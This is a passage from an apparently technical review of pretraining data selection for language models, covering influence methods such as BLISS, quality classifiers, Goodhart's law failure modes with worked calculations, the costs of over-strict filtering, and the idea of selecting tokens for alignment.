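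The method relies on models that other people have already trained, so it doesn't test what happens when a developer adds a website to the training data. Good models might predict science pages well because they trained on those pages, or because they are large and trained on something else that also helps with science. Large models tend to predict everything better, and ranking websites against each other should remove some of that advantage, but it can't prove that training on a website makes a model better.

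Controlled training runs therefore matter more than the correlations. Thrush and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on the selected text and beat DSIR on all eight benchmarks they tried. They later added preregistered experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. These results are more convincing because the researchers couldn't choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

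### Estimating a document's effect on a test

A document's own loss only indirectly indicates how training on it will change the model. Influence methods estimate that change, which is closer to what it means for data to matter. One of them, MATES, takes a single training step on a document, records how the loss on a validation text changes, and trains a small model to predict that change for other documents.

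Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, argue that a single step misses effects that build up over training. Their method uses two small models alongside the large model that the developer wants to train. A score model assigns every document a score sᵢ, and a proxy model learns from the documents in proportion to weights based on those scores:

weight of document i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The method then solves two problems, one inside the other:

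inner problem: find the proxy that minimises Σ weightᵢ · loss(document i) + γ · (divergence between the large model's predictions and the proxy's)

outer problem: find the scores that minimise the resulting proxy's loss on the validation text

The inner problem also includes a small penalty on large parameters. The constant γ controls how closely the proxy must imitate the large model. If giving recipes more weight produces a proxy that predicts the validation text better, the program adjusts the score model to rate recipes more highly. The rating depends on the proxy's loss on the validation text after it has learned from the recipe, whether the recipe's own loss is high or low.

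The researchers split C4 into five parts and trained the large model on them in five rounds. In the first round, they chose the data at random. Before each later round, they updated the score model on a small sample, scored the next part of C4 and kept the top 20 percent. The validation text was LAMBADA, a test in which a model must use a long passage to predict a missing word.

Billion-parameter models trained on 25 billion tokens averaged 46.4 percent on nine tasks with randomly selected data, 47.5 with data chosen by MATES and 47.9 with data chosen by BLISS. The standard errors for the individual tasks imply that each average is uncertain by about 0.45 points. BLISS therefore has a fairly convincing lead over random selection but not over MATES.

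A test with larger models gives a better idea of the noise. Hao and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on the text selected for the billion-parameter models. After the first round, when both models had trained only on random data, MATES led BLISS by 0.7 points. After three rounds, BLISS led by 49.0 to 47.6. This lead is twice the first-round difference, which is encouraging, but repeat runs would give stronger evidence.

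With the same number of training tokens, BLISS used about 11 percent more arithmetic operations than random selection for a billion-parameter model, mostly to score the documents. Extra random data would probably not have closed the gap. In the CoLoR-Filter experiments, training a smaller model on eight times as many random tokens raised its average score by only 0.8 points.

The effect of selection varied by task. Accuracy rose from 43.8 to 47.8 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a scene, but fell from 27.5 to 25.8 percent on LogiQA, a logic test. LAMBADA tests word prediction from context, so it may favour documents that help with plausible continuations more than with logic. Estimating a document's effect still requires a proxy metric, but that metric depends on the choice of validation text rather than on the document's own loss.

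One ablation, a test that removes part of a method, also showed that a proxy with lower training loss can be a worse guide to which data the large model needs. Removing the term that made the proxy imitate the large model lowered the proxy's training loss, but it made the large model's average accuracy 1.4 percent worse.

The main comparison in *BLISS* shows that an influence method can beat random selection with nearly equal compute. It doesn't show that the method beats a simpler use of loss, because it doesn't include a perplexity filter or CoLoR-Filter.

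### Against quality classifiers

Random selection is a weak baseline for a method that requires extra computation, because developers already have quality classifiers that score pages quickly. DataComp-LM, a large 2024 comparison of data-selection methods, got its best results with fastText, a very simple classifier that here judged pages by their words and pairs of neighbouring words. The researchers trained it to recognise pages that resemble selected examples of instructions and explanations.

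Loss-based selection has done best against classifiers when it used more information about the test tasks than the classifier did. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained models with 680 million parameters on 10 billion tokens chosen by either CoLoR-Filter or the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The CoLoR-Filter models did consistently better on that method's eight target tasks. The researchers didn't find this surprising, because CoLoR-Filter had used training questions from those tasks, while the classifier was built to select educational text in general. The result favours targeted selection over general selection, but it doesn't show that loss is a better score than a classifier trained for the same target.

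The comparison in Thrush and colleagues' experiments is closer. At 160 million parameters, perplexity correlations roughly matched the DataComp-LM classifier, without anyone having to pick examples of good pages. Loss was most useful where there was still a lot of poor text to remove. In the preregistered experiments, which used a combined score from 22 benchmarks, their method did better than the classifier when both started from DataComp-LM's basic pool of web pages, but the results were close when the pool had already been extensively filtered.

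After ranking websites by their correlations, Thrush and colleagues also trained a fastText classifier to distinguish the selected pages from the rest, and used it to choose the final training data page by page. This worked slightly better than using the selected pages directly, and it avoided running 90 language models on every new page. They used losses to choose the classifier's training examples, whereas people had chosen the examples for the DataComp-LM classifier.

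## When the score used for selection stops tracking quality

Developers usually have some evidence that a score works before they use it to choose training data. They may have compared pages with high and low scores, or trained a small model on each group. That evidence comes from an ordinary collection of text. The fifth premise is that the score is still a good guide in the unusual collection made up of only the highest-scoring text.

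Under Goodhart's law, a score that tracks quality will often stop doing so once it is used for selection. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in the 1970s about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes of this collapse, which call for different remedies.

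### Four ways a score can fail

In regressional Goodhart, the score contains random error. Some pages score highly because they are good and others because the error raised their scores, so the pages at the top of the ranking are usually worse than their scores suggest. Token loss is especially prone to this because it depends on a single draw from the possible continuations.

In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks quality over the usual range but not at the extremes. Wenzek and colleagues found that web pages with low perplexity under a Wikipedia model were better training text than high-perplexity pages. But a page that repeats one sentence a thousand times also has very low perplexity, and Marion and colleagues found that training on the lowest-perplexity text gave the worst results.

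In causal Goodhart, the developer changes something that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, careful authors may write both good explanations and tidy section headings. If a developer has a language model add headings to every page, the scores may rise while the explanations stay the same. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for such interventions, and treat merely selecting pages with headings as a source of extra noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more loosely. In its example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may score longer answers higher, and selecting by that score then yields longer answers that are no better.

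In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the score. A company that wants language models to recommend its product could write advertisements in the style of an encyclopaedia to get them past a filter trained on Wikipedia. Tyagi and colleagues found that loss mainly catches text that looks strange, so an attacker who knew that a developer filtered by loss would plant text that looks normal. Payment can have a similar effect without hostility. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story that British authorities in colonial India offered rewards for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A publisher paid for every page that passes a quality filter would similarly have an incentive to produce pages just to pass it.

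### What noise costs

The effect of random error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a page's score is its true value plus independent noise:

score = value + noise

Suppose also that value and noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of a page's score is then value and the other half is noise.

| Share of pages kept | Average score | Average value | Average value if the developer could choose by value directly |
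|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |

A developer who keeps the top 10 percent of pages and takes their scores at face value expects twice the actual benefit. Selection is still worthwhile because random pages would have an average value of zero. The average value of the selected pages also keeps rising as the filter gets stricter, so this kind of noise doesn't make selection harmful.

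Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the score equals a page's value exactly, except on one page in a thousand, where a fault adds 10 points. The top 10 percent of pages by score then have an average value of 1.74, and the top 1 percent average 2.43. But the top 0.2 percent average only 1.68, because half of them have faulty scores, and the top 0.1 percent average about zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that Goodhart's law has only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in value, the score and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

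*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a noisy score. If every page has the same amount of noise, discounting makes the developer's expectations more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. It helps more when the noise varies between pages. For example, a short page might have a score of 3 and a noise variance of 3, while a long page has a score of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25. The expected quality is the score divided by 1 plus the noise variance, which gives 0.75 for the short page and 1.6 for the long one, so a developer who ranks by raw score would choose the wrong page.

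### Filtering too strictly

Gao (2021) tested whether stricter filtering always gives better training data in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*. He used a simple classifier that distinguishes Common Crawl pages from OpenWebText2, a collection that developers considered higher in quality. He built six training sets, discarding between 41 and 93 percent of the pages. He started with more raw text for the stricter filters so that each set contained 40 gigabytes after filtering.

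Gao trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, another model did better than the one trained on the most heavily filtered data. However, some tasks showed no clear trend, and the error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. OpenAI had used a similar filter for GPT-3 and discarded about 98.7 percent of its pages, more than Gao did at his strictest setting.

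Gao suggested that regressional Goodhart caused the fall in accuracy. In the calculation above, though, independent normal noise never makes a stricter filter worse, so the fall points to rare large errors or to a systematic bias in the classifier. Gao's follow-up test supports systematic bias. He trained another classifier to recognise text resembling books and measured the share of such text in each training set. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60 percent of the pages, and then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier.

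The share of book-like text fell, but it should have risen as the junk disappeared if the original classifier had measured quality in general. The classifier evidently gave pages higher scores for resembling OpenWebText2. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which uses passages from books, fell somewhat later than the share of book-like text, and accuracy on a medical test fell soon after the share of medical text. That order fits the explanation, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

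### What a quality classifier selects

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the web pages such a classifier selects resemble its high-quality examples less than developers often assume. They trained classifiers on several high-quality sets, used each one to filter a large web collection, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of science questions. But for every high-quality set except ARC-Easy, the model's loss on that set fell at first and then rose as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the high-quality text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

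The reason lies in what the classifier measures. A perfect classifier ranks a page x by this ratio:

ratio(x) = P(x | high-quality set) / P(x | web collection)

Moore and Lewis used the same ratio to select sentences, and excess loss approximates it for tokens when each model has learned its own training text well. A page can get a high ratio by being common in the high-quality set or by being rare on the web. An invented collection shows the difference:

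| Kind of page | Share of high-quality set | Share of web collection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Explanation | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Exam question with solution | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Spam | 0% | 39% | 0 |

A filter that keeps 61 percent of the web pages removes only the spam, and the KL divergence between the remaining mix and the high-quality set falls from 0.78 nats to 0.29. A filter that keeps 11 percent also removes all the news articles, which make up half of the high-quality set, so the divergence becomes infinite. At 1 percent, only exam questions remain. A model trained on them would be poor at predicting the high-quality set but might do very well in an exam.

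Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted the documents in one high-quality set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by the classifier's score. As filtering became stricter, the models' loss fell on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom one. The top group was also closest to ARC-Easy, which explains why accuracy improved while the average loss got worse. They also tried a method that aims to reproduce the whole mix of the high-quality set. It gave a lower loss on that set than the classifier did, but the classifier gave better accuracy unless the high-quality set was the test's own training data.

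In another experiment, stricter filtering produced a better model. The researchers kept the 20 percent of web pages that a classifier rated most like OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, and used them as the high-quality set for a second round of filtering. A model trained on the 20 percent scored 50.1 percent, and one trained on the top 1 percent from the second round scored 53.8 percent. Gao had found that strict filtering hurt, but he averaged over 13 varied tasks, and a filter can help with science questions while removing text that other tasks need.

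Nait Saada and colleagues therefore propose a more demanding test of quality. If some data is cleaner, a model trained on it should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained for equally long on the dirty text itself. With perfect training, no model could beat the one trained on the dirty text, so any such advantage must come from clean text being easier to learn from. The cleaner sets mostly passed this test when the researchers created dirty text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but sets ranked by the classifier did not pass. They conclude that the classifier's score mostly measures style and subject, and that such filters are more useful for removing bad text than for finding a small amount of excellent text.

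### Why the best filter depends on compute

In these experiments, the researchers had enough raw text to replace whatever their filters removed. A developer who already uses most of the public web can't do that and has to choose between training on more varied text and repeating the selected text.

The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reproduce this choice on a small scale. The researchers compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept half of the tokens. The strictest, which copies the filtering behind the DCLM-Baseline dataset, kept 2.1 percent, or about 14 million tokens. A training run of 10 billion tokens would pass through the strictest set about 700 times and the whole sample about 15 times. For each set, the researchers looked for the lowest loss a model could reach with any amount of training.

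Loss was measured on three collections of cleaned or educational text, which one might expect to favor the filters. The unfiltered sample went from the worst choice with little compute to the best with the most compute. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that training on the unfiltered sample would ever work better than training on four of the five filtered sets. The larger the model, the sooner the unfiltered sample overtook the filtered sets.

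The researchers also took additional web pages, shuffled the words in each one and mixed them into the sample. This made small models worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the sample alone. Even a shuffled page shows which words tend to appear together, so a score that correctly rates such pages as worthless for a small model can be wrong for a larger one.

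The paper cites Goyal and colleagues (2024), who studied models that connect images with text and concluded that the best filtering cut-off gets looser as the compute budget grows.

These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering today. The researchers estimate that a web collection of 240 trillion tokens might work better unfiltered than with one standard set of filters once training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly enough to train a trillion-parameter model on the whole collection 700 times. The estimate also extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the collection.

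At more ordinary scales, strict filtering can lose some of its advantage during a long training run. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* reports that models trained on web text selected only for quality did well early but gained less and less from further training. The selected pages were more alike than those in the original collection, so later pages probably added less new information.

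### Selecting data for the test

Some methods, such as BETR (Mizrahi and colleagues, 2025), choose training data to match a benchmark. BETR represents each document as a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and keeps the documents closest to example questions from the benchmark. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) credits this work with consistent gains across model sizes. The paper also compares BETR with a new method, NAG, which feeds each document into an existing language model and keeps those that strongly activate the same neurons as the example questions.

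The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, a fifth of the available text. In some runs, they selected all the text for a single benchmark. In others, they selected a sixth of it for each of six benchmarks and combined the results. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Selection method | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.6 | 15.6 | 44.9 |
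| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 55.3 | 20.1 | 47.4 |
| BETR, one benchmark at a time | 57.5 | 20.2 | 48.8 |
| NAG, one benchmark at a time | 60.6 | 22.3 | 49.8 |
| BETR, six benchmarks together | 49.3 | 11.6 | 44.4 |
| NAG, six benchmarks together | 57.8 | 19.2 | 48.5 |

The single-benchmark averages make those methods look better than they are, because each average combines the scores of six models, each tested on the benchmark its data was selected for. When one model was trained for all six benchmarks, BETR did slightly worse than random selection. NAG kept most of its gain, so targeting doesn't inevitably cause this drop. But the combined runs were also a stricter test of each selection score, because they kept only the top 3.3 percent of the text for each benchmark instead of the top 20 percent.

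Matching data to a benchmark is reasonable if the developer's goal is to do well on that benchmark. More often, the benchmark stands in for a broader ability. The developer then relies on two proxies, one to select the data and another to judge the model, and they can share errors. In the earlier calculation, the top 10 percent of pages had an average score of 2.48 and an average value of 1.24. If a benchmark rewards the same irrelevant features as the selection score, it will show a gain closer to 2.48. A test whose errors are independent of the score would show a gain of 1.24 on average.

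Some of the reference text in the Rho-1 experiments closely resembled the tests, so the selection score may have favored similarity to the tests over quality. Developers can check for this by setting some tasks aside before collecting any reference text, and using only the remaining tasks to choose the text, the select ratio and the other settings. The held-out tasks should differ in format as well as content, because a second collection of school word problems would share the bias of the first. For a mathematics model, they might include checking proofs or finding errors in a calculation. If selection gains 16 points on the targeted tasks and 12 on the held-out ones, it has probably improved the model's mathematics. If the held-out gain is only 1 point, selection has mostly prepared the model for the targeted tasks, which may still be useful but supports a much narrower claim.

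### Losses that an average hides

A filter can remove nearly all text of some kind without making the average result worse. Suppose 1 percent of the validation text is in a regional dialect, and selection lowers the loss on the other 99 percent by 0.02 nats but raises it on the dialect by 0.5 nats. The average loss still improves by about 0.015 nats, so a developer who looks only at the average will approve the change. The developer will see the harm only by measuring the dialect separately, which someone must have thought to do beforehand.

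Earlier research cited in *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) found that quality classifiers may remove good text in dialects, colloquial language and the speech of particular social groups. This could happen if a classifier learns from Wikipedia as an example of good text and spam as an example of bad text. Informal spelling is rare in Wikipedia and common in spam, so the classifier may count it against a page regardless of its content. Filters can also remove a subject unintentionally, as when Gao's medical abstracts disappeared early.

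Lin and colleagues cite Dodge and colleagues (2021), who found that strict filters such as blocklists can introduce bias. They present token selection partly as an alternative to removing so much text. But a token rule can also introduce bias within the pages that remain. It is likely to mask a dialect's distinctive words if they are rare in the reference text, just as it dropped the forum idiom from the invented batch of five tokens.

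Masking leaves these words in the text as context. A model might learn to understand the dialect without producing it, as with the toxic sentences that Wang and colleagues masked, and so always answer in standard English. The mathematics tests in the Rho-1 paper could not have revealed this.

Text that looks irrelevant can also improve a model's performance on the material the developer cares about. One of the filters in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* kept only pages that a classifier recognised as English, which removed 72 percent of the tokens. But the larger models eventually reached a lower loss on English text when they trained on the unfiltered data.

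### A reference model for helpful and harmless text

Lin and colleagues suggest that a developer could also train the reference model to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then use it to select tokens for pretraining. They say this might produce a "natively aligned" base model, meaning one that already behaves as people want before any further training. The idea is attractive because developers normally train models to behave well after pretraining, but the Rho-1 paper mentions it in only one sentence and doesn't test it.

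Excess loss would be high for tokens that are more common in the curated text than the model currently predicts, and much of that difference would be style. Suppose one in a thousand replies on the web begins with "Sorry", compared with one in twenty in the curated text. If the model being trained has learned the web frequency and the reference model has learned the curated one, "Sorry" has an excess loss of 3.9 nats at the start of a reply. A true but obscure date that neither model knows has an excess loss of about zero, so selection would prioritize "Sorry" over the date.

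Truthfulness is particularly hard to select for, because a reference model can favor true statements over false ones only where it has learned the difference. It might do so for common misconceptions if the curated text corrects them. On other subjects, it would score a confident falsehood in a helpful tone above a clumsy but accurate sentence. Fabricated citations are one example, and Tyagi and colleagues couldn't detect them by loss.

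Harm rarely depends on a single token. For example, safety advice often warns readers never to mix bleach with ammonia. A reference model that has learned this warning will assign a high probability to "ammonia" after "mix bleach with", and may do so even when the sentence is an instruction to mix them. The rule could then select the word in both cases. Even if the rule excluded a dangerous passage from the loss, the passage would still be in the input of the model being trained.

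The three aims can also conflict. For example, a refusal may be harmless but unhelpful. Because each token gets a single score, the balance of refusals and answers in the developer's curated text would determine which tokens the rule selects. Extreme selection for harmlessness might favor text with very little content.

The toxicity experiments by Wang and colleagues are encouraging because masking reduced unwanted behavior. But a classifier chose which sentences to mask, so the experiments did not test whether excess loss is a good way to choose them.

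A direct test would compare three models trained with the same web text and the same compute. The first would train on tokens selected with the alignment reference model, the second uniformly on the web text with the curated text mixed in, and the third uniformly on the web text alone. All three would then go through the same later training for good behavior. Researchers would test them on harmful requests and factual questions unlike any in the curated text, including attempts to trick the model, and measure any general knowledge lost through selection. If the first model didn't beat the second, training directly on the curated text would be the simpler choice.

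### Limiting the damage

These problems don't justify avoiding selection altogether, because every way of assembling a training collection relies on some proxy, even if it is only a decision to trust certain websites. Uniform weighting is also a choice, and it favors text that appears often, whether or not that text is useful to the model. If a cookie notice appears on a million pages and a proof on one, the model trains on the notice a million times as often.

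Selecting less strictly is the remedy with the most evidence. In the Rho-1 runs without curated text, dropping a modest share of the tokens helped, but dropping half made the model worse than uniform training did. Gao found a similar pattern when filtering documents, with performance rising and then falling as the filter got stricter. The best strictness varied between tasks in his experiments, so a developer has to find it by training models, and a setting that suits a small model may be too strict for a large one.

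*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* describes combining a quality score with a measure of variety to select about a tenth of a 15-trillion-token web collection. Across 12 tasks, the selected text improved accuracy by 3.2 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.9 percent for one with 7 billion, compared with unfiltered text from the same collection. The average advantage over the best competing selection was 0.7 percent. Selecting for variety alone did worse than not selecting.

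Lin and colleagues proposed using several reference models to reduce overfitting, but didn't test it. The closest tests are the six-benchmark runs of BETR and NAG, which gave opposite results, so having several targets is not a safeguard in itself. Combining different kinds of score has also had mixed results. Adding NAG to the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised its average from 47.4 percent to between 48.9 and 49.6 percent, depending on which model supplied the neurons, but NAG alone did at least as well.

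Reweighting, another of their untested proposals, would give a low-scoring token a small weight instead of masking it. In the earlier example of three diagnoses, masking the rarest one, C, taught the model that C never occurs. If C instead got a tenth of the normal weight, the model would learn a probability of about 0.01, against a true value of 0.1. That is still far too low, but the model would treat the rare diagnosis as possible.

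Developers can also mix in some text that the score would reject. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes pipelines that include some lower-scoring pages to offset the biases of their classifier. Gao's filter did this by using a random cut-off for each page, so even a page with the lowest possible score had some chance of staying. Accuracy still fell at his stricter settings, where that chance was very small. He didn't compare the random cut-off with a fixed one, so his results don't show how much it helped. The equivalent for token selection would be adding a general pretraining loss, which Lin and colleagues suggested but left for future work.
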